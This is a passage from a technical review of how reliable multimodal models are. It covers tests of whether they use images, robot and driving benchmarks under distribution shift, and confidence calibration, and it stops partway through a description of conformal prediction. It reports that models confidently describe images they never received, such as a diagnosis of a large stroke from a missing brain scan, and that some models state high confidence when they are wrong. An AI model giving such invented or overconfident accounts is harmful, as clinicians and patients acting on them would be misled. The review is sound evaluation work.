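| **Right with image** | $p_{11}$ | $p_{10}$ |
| **Wrong with image** | $p_{01}$ | $p_{00}$ |

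The overall effect of the image on accuracy is $A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}=p_{10}-p_{01}$, which can be close to zero even when the image changes many answers. In one reported result, removing the images changed whether the answer was right on 16.3% of questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled. The model was therefore right only with the image on roughly 8% of questions and right only without it on another 8%.

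Changed answers don't prove that the model understood the picture, because most large models choose their words partly at random and would change some answers if they took the same test twice. Running each question twice with its image would show how much of the 16.3% is due to chance. *JMed48k* also reports that the models specialised for medicine scored no better than guessing on questions whose answer choices appear only inside the image. Their gains and losses on other questions therefore probably came from guessing based on text rather than from reading the images.

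Replacing the image is a more demanding test than removing it. The researchers who worked with the NEJM questions searched the web for pictures that looked similar to the originals but showed one of the other listed conditions, and checked each one by hand. The text stayed the same, but the new image made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers concluded that the models relied on learned associations between pictures and answers rather than on understanding the image.

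The same numbers are good evidence that GPT-5 does use the image. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so it could get at most one of them right. GPT-5's two scores add up to 135%, so it got at least 35% of the questions right in both versions. Apart from a few lucky guesses, it could do that only by changing its answer to fit the new image.

The drop of 32 points is harder to interpret. GPT-5 may have been trained on the original NEJM pictures, which would make its first score too high. The new pictures may also be harder, because a journal chooses images that show a condition clearly and a web search does not. A further test could replace each original with a new picture of the same condition, leaving the correct answer unchanged. If accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be memory of particular pictures or harder web images, rather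 than trouble with changing the answer.

The experiment with replaced distractors supports the view that these models can read images. When all four distractors were new, GPT-5 scored 20.0% from the text alone and 90.9% with the picture. The text gave no help in that version, so nearly all of the score above 20% must have come from the image. However, the new options were probably easier to tell apart by eye, since a good exam question offers conditions that look alike.

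Other tasks suggest that the skill is uneven. GPT-5 beats GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM questions. But when the same researchers had both models write full reports on chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o (0.140 against 0.153) on a measure of how well the findings match those in a radiologist's report. MedVERSA, a model trained specifically on medical images and their reports, scored 0.273. A report has no options to choose from, so the model has to find the abnormalities itself. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* describes a similar gap for lower back pain. Ten models got 88.4% of 1,816 text answers right but did poorly when given only an image. The image part of the study was exploratory and its tasks were deliberately difficult, so the gap may be partly due to that difficulty rather than to poor vision.

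Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't reliably reveal whether it used the image. When researchers read the models' written reasoning on the medical questions, they found right answers with wrong justifications, including descriptions of features that weren't in the picture. They also found that an early misreading sometimes grew worse as the reasoning went on. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions and on VQA-RAD for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. The written reasoning of text-only models also may not reflect how they reached their answers.

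### Removing the questions that text can answer

To remove questions that don't need the image, MMMU-Pro filtered out those that text-only models could solve, but the three models in the table still answered 45–50% of the remaining questions correctly without images. The filter may have been out of date, since newer models have more knowledge and may have been trained on online copies of the questions.

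Benchmark designers often look for shortcuts by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without comment. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro it scored lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two, a split too lopsided to be chance. They suggest that the model answers more cautiously when told the image is missing, and so misses patterns it would otherwise exploit. The instruction also asked the model to write down a reason for its choice, which may itself have affected the scores. In either case, filters that ask for a guess will leave some shortcuts in the benchmark.

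The researchers' own method, B-Clean, leaves the prompt unchanged. Every model in a comparison takes the test without images, and the researchers delete each question that at least one model got right. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the deletions left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

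| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, before → after | Gemini-2.5-Pro, before → after | Gemini-3-Pro, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean deleted 77% of MicroVQA, but much of that loss is probably luck, so the figure does not show that three quarters of the questions were defective. If three models guessed independently on a perfect benchmark with five options per question and no useful clues in the text, the chance that at least one guessed a given question right would be $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of that benchmark. The share it deleted from MicroVQA is well above that, but adding more models to the comparison would delete even more.

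B-Clean also discards evidence that the images helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, so it answered at least 185 correctly only when it had the image. After cleaning, only about 37 of its correct answers remained. B-Clean therefore deleted at least 148 questions that GPT-5.1 needed the image to answer, because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without it.

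The questions that remain after cleaning aren't a fair sample. All three models answered them incorrectly when given only the text, so the wording may point to a wrong answer. That could be why GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Such questions are useful for safety work because they resemble cases where the notes mislead. But the score does not estimate how well GPT-5.1 reads microscope images in general, and Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are valid only for comparing the models included.

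Even for comparing models, cleaning the benchmarks made little difference. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three. The other two models swapped places on two of them, but they had been nearly level on MedXpertQA-MM before cleaning and were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro afterward.

Removing text shortcuts can also create other shortcuts. Measurements across 23 visual benchmarks showed that many of those designed to prevent text-only guessing had become easier to answer from the image alone. A robot could pass a test of this kind without understanding the instruction if each scene contained only one object within reach. The weakness would appear only when two objects were within reach.

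### When the image never arrives

Images can also be missing outside tests, for example when an upload fails or a program drops a file. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as which fracture is visible in an X-ray, and sent them to models without any picture. Their test, Phantom-0, covers 20 categories, from medicine to licence plates. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. Telling the models to base statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations commonly do, raised the figure to 90–100% for most of them.

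GPT-5, one of the models under test, also classified the answers. It checked only whether an answer mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, so a short, confident reply counted as treating the image as present even if it described nothing. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the examples clearly show models describing images they never received. When asked about a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report that found no acute abnormality. Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed a large stroke when asked about a missing brain scan.

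The invented findings also lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most frequent results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, to imitate the information that software adds automatically when someone uploads a file. The companies' own chat interfaces detected missing images more often than the raw models, but adding this false statement removed most of the difference.

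A false stroke diagnosis could lead to unnecessary treatment, and a false all-clear could lead doctors to send home a patient with a collapsed lung. When the cause is a missing or unreadable image, these errors are easy to prevent, because ordinary software can check that the file has arrived and opens correctly before the model runs. A model that receives the right image but gives it too little weight is much harder to catch, because nothing is wrong with the input.

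Driving tests have the same problem, which can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a test consists of the question "Is it safe to continue straight ahead?" for 1,000 street scenes, and the right answer is "yes" for 900 of them. A model that always answers "yes" scores 90% whether the images are clear, obscured by thick fog or missing. Anyone who compared only the scores for clear and foggy images would conclude that the model is robust to fog.

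In clear weather, a model that does use the camera might recognise 80 of the 100 scenes where the car must stop and brake needlessly in 20 others, which gives it a score of 96%. In fog it might recognise only 50 and brake needlessly in 70, so its score falls to 88%. This is lower than the score of the model that never stops, although the model that uses the camera would prevent 50 collisions that the other would cause. A test of performance in bad weather therefore needs a third condition, with no images, to show whether a steady score comes from good vision or from not using the camera.

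## Performance when operating conditions change

Distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, can take several forms for a multimodal model. A sensor may keep working but send worse data, as when glare washes out part of a picture. An entire type of input, such as lidar, may stop arriving. The model may be used in a new city, or in a hospital that stains its tissue samples differently. Sometimes only the combination is new, as when a robot that has learned to move a bowl and to turn on a stove is instructed to do both.

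The effect of a shift in operating conditions depends on whether it only makes the input harder to read or also changes which cues lead to the right answer. Fog makes pedestrians harder to see but doesn't change their shape. If a soup can was always on the left of the table during training, however, a robot may have learned simply to reach left. It would then fail when the can is moved, even with a clear image.

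### Models with equal scores can behave differently

A model can fail when operating conditions change because it learned a shortcut that raised its test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They cite a skin-lesion model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so the model with the best test score would have to use it. But a lesion that no doctor had examined yet would have no ink around it.

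Performance can also drop under new conditions because of underspecification. Many different settings of a model's weights give a low error rate on the training distribution. Among models that classify images of lesions, some may rely on the lesion's shape and others on the lighting. Test accuracy doesn't distinguish these models, so training produces an arbitrary one. Which one it produces may depend on the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

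Comparing copies of a model trained in the same way can help distinguish the two causes. The copies should all fail alike if the training data have a structural flaw, but if the problem is underspecification, copies with equal test scores will behave differently once conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues ran stress tests on models that differed only in arbitrary training choices, such as the random seed. The models behaved differently in every application they tried, including medical imaging and predictions from patient records.

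Their stress tests take three forms: scoring subgroups separately, scoring the model on data shifted in a known way, and altering single inputs to check that the answer changes only when it should. The NEJM questions with replaced pictures are a test of the third kind. Because changing only the random seed used in training can change the results, a stress test supports claims only about the trained copy that was tested. If the developer retrains the model, the stress tests have to be repeated, even if the benchmark score stays the same.

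### Robots and rearranged tables

The most detailed evidence about how multimodal Transformers perform when conditions change comes from LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks that most VLA developers use. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks use the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as its training tasks, and that the objects move by amounts too small to notice. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score by repeating movements from its training.

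In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven features of these tasks one at a time and tested ten models. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with an unweighted mean over the seven changes.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera view | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout | Mean of changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
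| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 55.9 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 39.3 |
| $\pi_0$-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 16.1 |

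Fei and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in task success from 95% to below 30%, which is accurate only for some models when the camera or the arm's starting pose changes. OpenVLA-OFT still completed about 60% of tasks with a different camera view, apparently because it has a second camera on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist camera completed only 16.8%. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

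Rewording the instruction had little effect, but this result is misleading because the models often ignored the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of LIBERO tasks without an instruction as with one. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene, success fell almost to zero because models tended to carry out the original task. Models also did this when Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with random letters. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood.

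In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the models did worst when objects were moved or the task changed. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed every time once the object was more than 0.2 units (the simulator's measure of distance) from its usual place. A newer model, $\pi_{0.5}$, handled shifts of up to about 0.4 units. Combining familiar tasks also caused failures. A model that could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove failed consistently when one instruction included both.

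### What newer robot models have changed

By October 2026, some models' scores were falling much less on LIBERO-Plus. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the model ABot-M0, which scored 96.75% on LIBERO and, without extra training, 80.03% across the 10,030 altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus. With the same weighting, the 2025 results for OpenVLA-OFT average about 71%. ABot-M0's largest gain over OpenVLA-OFT was on tasks with a changed starting pose, from 37% to 61%. It was still weak when the camera view changed, scoring 66%, but scored about 94% or more under new lighting and backgrounds. Each altered task ran only once, so the average is much more reliable than the result for any single task.

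*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, to the images, the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position (proprioception), the commands sent to the arm, and the scene. Seven models completed 79–97% of the undisturbed tasks and 40–63% of the disturbed ones. Two of them, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, both scored 95.00% on the undisturbed tasks but 57.38% and 49.67%, respectively, on the disturbed ones.

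The identical scores are partly luck. Each comes from 200 attempts, so either model's true rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 98%. The gap under disturbance is better measured, with 13,200 attempts per model, although these all reuse the same 200 pairings of task and random seed. Its size also depends on which disturbances were tested. AVA-VLA failed almost every time the instruction contained an irrelevant extra clause, and this disturbance alone accounts for roughly three points of the 7.71-point gap. The gap would be smaller for a robot that receives only fixed instructions.

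The undisturbed score also depends on the test set-up. UniVLA scored 95.2% in Fei and colleagues' tests and 79.0% in Chen and colleagues', perhaps because Chen and colleagues stopped every attempt after 220 steps.

When Chen and colleagues replaced all the proprioceptive readings with zeros, three of the seven models (OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA) kept at most 7% of their normal success rate. The other four did about as well as they had with milder losses of the same signal. When commands were delayed by five time steps, all seven models kept only 16–45% of their normal success rate. Image recognition tests would not detect this weakness.

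For one pair of models, choosing by the ordinary score leads to the wrong choice. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used trial and error in LIBERO to train a general reasoning model that writes out its reasoning before each movement. They compared it with $\pi_{0.5}$, which had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

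| Test | $\pi_{0.5}$ | Reasoning model |
|---|---:|---:|
| LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, average of four changes | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

Both models lost about 12 points on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees. $\pi_{0.5}$ also stayed ahead when LIBERO-PRO reworded the instruction or restyled the objects. It fell behind only when the robot had to move differently, because it tended to repeat the task it had practised in that scene. Tang and colleagues took the figures for $\pi_{0.5}$ from earlier papers, but a difference in test set-up is unlikely to explain a fall from 96.9% to 0.75%. The reasoning model isn't ready for safety-critical use either, because it fails about a quarter of the tasks it trained on and completed 18 of 30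 trials on a real robot.

### Driving under glare, fog and sensor faults

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models small enough to plausibly run in a car, with about ten billion parameters or fewer. They altered the pictures with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches on the lens. These are the percentages of correct answers on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 questions about street scenes.

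| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Blurred patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |

Glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by nearly 13 points, while fog lowered it by less than two, so "bad weather" is too broad a category for a safety claim. DriveFusionQA scored slightly higher with every type of image damage than on clean images, but it also had the lowest score on clean images, so it may have been using the images less than the other models. Its increase under glare was about 12 questions and could easily be chance.

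On DrivingVQA, whose questions come from French driving theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points. The damage to the images may not have hidden the details that mattered, or the models may have answered mostly from the text and their knowledge of traffic rules. Mammen and colleagues note that models tested on DriveBench, an earlier benchmark, relied heavily on language when the images were poor. The no-image condition described earlier would help distinguish between these explanations.

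Planning a route is closer to driving than answering questions is. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested planned routes under simulated snow, rain, fog, blur and changes of brightness. They altered both camera images and lidar readings, except when simulating darkness, which doesn't affect lidar. In most of these conditions, driving systems built on VLMs held up better than systems without a language model, but Liao and colleagues still judged the VLM-based systems' robustness inadequate. Corrupted instructions caused more serious problems.

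They also found a flaw in the usual scoring. When a VLM produces no valid route, the standard measures leave that case out, so a model can seem safer by failing to answer in the hardest conditions. Their replacement for the collision rate is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{C_{\text{corrupted}}}{C_{\text{clean}}}\left(1+\frac{n_{\text{invalid}}}{n}\right)$$

where $C$ is the average collision rate and $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of cases out of $n$ with no valid route. This penalises missing answers, but the ratio can still mislead. A system whose collision rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% gets a worse score than one whose rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, although the second system collides six times as often in bad conditions.

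### Evidence that accuracy carries over

A large body of evidence supports the opposite view, that a better test score usually means better performance elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on ordinary test data and again on shifted data. For many shifts, the results fell close to a line:

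$$\Phi^{-1}(A_U)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_D)+b$$

Here $A_D$ is accuracy on the original distribution, $A_U$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that pair of datasets. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, for example, the formula predicts that a model with 95% accuracy on the original test will get about 87% after the shift, and a model with 99% will get about 97%.

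The fit was often extremely close. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.996 for a newly collected version of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 0.990 for small pictures with artificial fog added. It was 0.984 for satellite images, with models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

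*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed for robustness on seven groups of datasets. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as the best of these methods. The comparison depends on the test data being unfamiliar to the models, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that models pretrained on other data may already have learned something about that test data.

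CLIP seemed to do even better than the line predicts. Researchers call accuracy above the line effective robustness, because a higher ordinary score doesn't explain it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that using the model without training it on ImageNet shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) notes that this also reduced accuracy on ImageNet itself.

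The evidence suggests that CLIP's robustness comes from its training data rather than its use of language. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models trained only on ImageNet pictures with captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. CLIP's advantage also depends on measuring the shift from ImageNet. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), when researchers measured it from another large photo collection, no model was significantly more robust than the rest. Some of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore exist only because ImageNet was not its training distribution.

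### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues' clearest exception is Camelyon17, where models decide whether a patch of breast tissue contains a tumour and the shifted test uses samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the link between the two scores. These were image classifiers, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for a modern medical VLM, but it shows that a shift as ordinary as different staining and imaging procedures can break that link.

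The relation can also be negative, so that models that score better on ordinary tests do worse when conditions change. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can fit mislabelled training items only by giving weight to irrelevant details, which does little harm until those details change.

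ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, gives a simpler example of how shortcuts can reverse the ranking of models. In most of the data, colour usually goes with the right label, but in one part the relation is reversed. Suppose colour gives the right answer 90% of the time in the familiar data and 10% of the time in the reversed part, while the digit's shape gives it 75% of the time in both. A model that uses colour then scores 15 points higher than one that uses shape on the familiar data, but 65 points lower on the reversed part. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that several standard training methods did well on the familiar parts and poorly on the reversed one.

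The benchmarks that show a straight line may therefore be misleading. If a shortcut still works in the "new" data, models that rely on it will score well on both tests, and the line will look like evidence of real skill. The same paper shows that results depend heavily on the choice of data. Adding another part with the usual relation to colour left the worst result far below the typical one, while adding a part with a mostly reversed relation brought the two much closer together.

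The line still has value despite the objection. Satellite images from later years are a real shift, and a model that performs well on them is useful even if it relies partly on shortcuts. A benchmark is badly specified only for a particular use, when the shift it tests preserves a cue that the shift encountered in that use would break.

### When a test score predicts performance elsewhere

Across a wide range of models, the robot results resemble Miller and colleagues' findings more than the large drops suggest. For Fei and colleagues' ten models, the rank correlation between the ordinary score and the mean score under the seven changes is about 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. For Chen and colleagues' seven models, it is about 0.88. A model that does badly on LIBERO will therefore probably do badly when conditions change too. But six of Fei and colleagues' models scored between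 94% and 98% on the ordinary test, and their means under the changes ranged from 46% to 73%. The ordinary score is least informative for models near the top, which are the ones developers usually choose among.

Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how models will perform under new conditions when the candidates differ widely in accuracy, were trained on similar data, and face a shift that leaves the useful cues intact. Models with equal scores may rely on different cues, so accuracy predicts performance poorly when objects move, the task changes, an input is missing, or a hospital prepares its samples differently.

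Even a perfect line helps more with choosing a model than with certifying one, because certification requires the actual level of performance in the new conditions, which the line gives only if the constants $a$ and $b$ are known. Finding them means testing many models on labelled data from those conditions. A hospital with enough labelled scans to do this could test its chosen model on them directly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) explores a method that uses how often pairs of models give the same answer and doesn't require labels. The method depends on the two accuracies being strongly correlated, and a hospital can't confirm that for its own scans without labelling some of them.

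## Whether the model knows when it is likely to be wrong

A model that makes more mistakes in a new hospital or city does less harm if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. Radiologists could then read the doubtful scans themselves, and a car could slow down when its view of the road is uncertain. This requires each answer to have a confidence value that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

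### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A model has aleatoric uncertainty when the input doesn't contain the answer. If a patient moves during an X-ray, the blurred image may not show whether a rib is broken, and more training wouldn't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example when it reads a child's X-ray after training only on adults. A blurred X-ray should be retaken, but if the patient is unlike those in the training data, a doctor should read the image instead.

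A single confidence value mixes the two. Suppose four separately trained models estimate the probability of a fracture. If all four give 50%, the image is probably ambiguous. If two give 100% and two give 0%, the average is again 50%, but now the models have learned different things and two of them are wrong. Entropy, written $H$, separates the two cases. For a yes-or-no question it is one bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. With $M$ models,

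$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+I$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of model $m$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $I$ is the part that comes from disagreement. When all four models give 50%, $I$ is zero. When they split two against two, $I$ is one bit and accounts for all the uncertainty. In practice the separation is only approximate, because models trained on the same data can share a gap in knowledge and agree on a wrong answer.

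### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

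Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence.

Three hypothetical models each read 1,000 scans and get 900 right. Model A always gives 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Model B always gives 99%, so its ECE is 0.09. Neither helps a doctor find the 100 errors, because each gives every scan the same confidence. Model C gives 99% on 800 scans and 54% on the other 200, and both values match its accuracy on those scans. This means 92 of its 100 errors are among the 200 low-confidence scans, where a doctor can look for them.

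| Model | ECE | AUROC | Error rate if it declines 200 scans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 10% |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | 1% |

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows the benefit of selective prediction, in which a model declines the cases where its confidence is lowest. Models A and B can only decline at random.

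A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the error rate among them. Model C's risk falls from 10% at full coverage to 1% at 80% coverage, while the other two models stay at 10%. The cases the model declines still need an answer, so the hospital in this example needs enough radiologists to read another 200 scans.

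*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of Model A. The paper compared ways of predicting whether the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$ would complete its current task in the LIBERO simulator. Always reporting the average success rate gave the lowest ECE of four methods, 0.017, but an AUROC of exactly 0.500. The paper's own method had an ECE of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.876. A developer who looked only at ECE would therefore have chosen a method that can't tell which attempts will fail.

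The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Huang and colleagues' method scored 0.068, and the constant prediction scored 0.094.

### Correcting the model's own probabilities

Before choosing an answer, a classifier computes a number called a logit for each option and turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by the same constant $T$:

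$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two options have logits of 4 and 0, the model's confidence in its answer is 98%. Dividing the logits by $T=2$ lowers this to 88% without changing the answer. The developer picks the $T$ that maximizes the probability of the correct answers in a separate labelled set. Platt scaling, a similar method, passes the confidence through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable constants.

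These corrections work well for calibration. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), Byun, Corbeil and colleagues tested eight VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters on questions about medical images and found that all were overconfident. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the ECE of their stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers.

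Platt scaling can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, AUROC was 0.710 both before and after scaling. To change the order, Byun and colleagues added a second signal that estimates whether an answer is grounded in the image. This raised AUROC to 0.771, and the average gain over all eight models was 5.3 percentage points. The improvement makes sense, because an answer that ignores the scan is unreliable even when the model is confident.

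The correction also depends on where the labelled data come from. A $T$ fitted at one hospital may be wrong at the next.

### Ensembles and repeated answers

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random seeds. The developer runs each input through all of them, averages their probabilities and treats disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. Disagreement can reveal underspecification, but not a shortcut that every model has learned. Training several large models is also expensive.

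Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble using a single model. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. If the developer leaves it on during use and runs the same input 20 times, the outputs vary, and their spread gives an estimate of uncertainty. The developer trains only one model, but each answer still takes 20 runs.

With models that write text, a user can also ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears, or ask the model to state a confidence from 0 to 100%. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on 94 multiple-choice cases, with 20 answers per case. It also tested a combined score, which multiplies the share of answers that agree by their average stated confidence.

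| Model | First answer correct | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The confidence that Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, stated with its first answer was close to chance at predicting its errors (95% interval 0.439 to 0.625). Agreement between its answers was a better predictor (0.682 to 0.897). With only 94 cases, most differences in the table could be noise, but this one probably isn't, because the intervals don't overlap. The model's answers therefore contained information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

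Agreement among a model's answers can also mislead, because the model can repeat the same mistake. In Byun and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65% of the time, but its average confidence, based on agreement among 20 answers, was 95%.

Older models' stated confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* covers 2,298 predictions from X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong, and GPT-4o was more confident when wrong (65.4, against 56.1 when right). *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* describes the same problem with breast tissue images. When the inputs were masked, the models were right about half the time, and their confidence averaged 67.6,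 with almost no difference between right and wrong answers.

Training can make a model's confidence more reliable. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, fine-tuned two models, the medical MedGemma-4B and the general-purpose Qwen2-VL-7B, to state their confidence more accurately when answering questions about medical images. Part of the training signal came from comparing each model's behaviour with and without the image, and with intact and altered text. Calibration error fell by at least 60% and discrimination improved by at least 26%, with no loss of accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for medical CLIP-type models, which were severely miscalibrated without further training. But developers have to train for reliable confidence and check it separately from accuracy.

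### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It can be used with a model that assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis.

1. Collect $n$ labelled scans that the model didn't train on.
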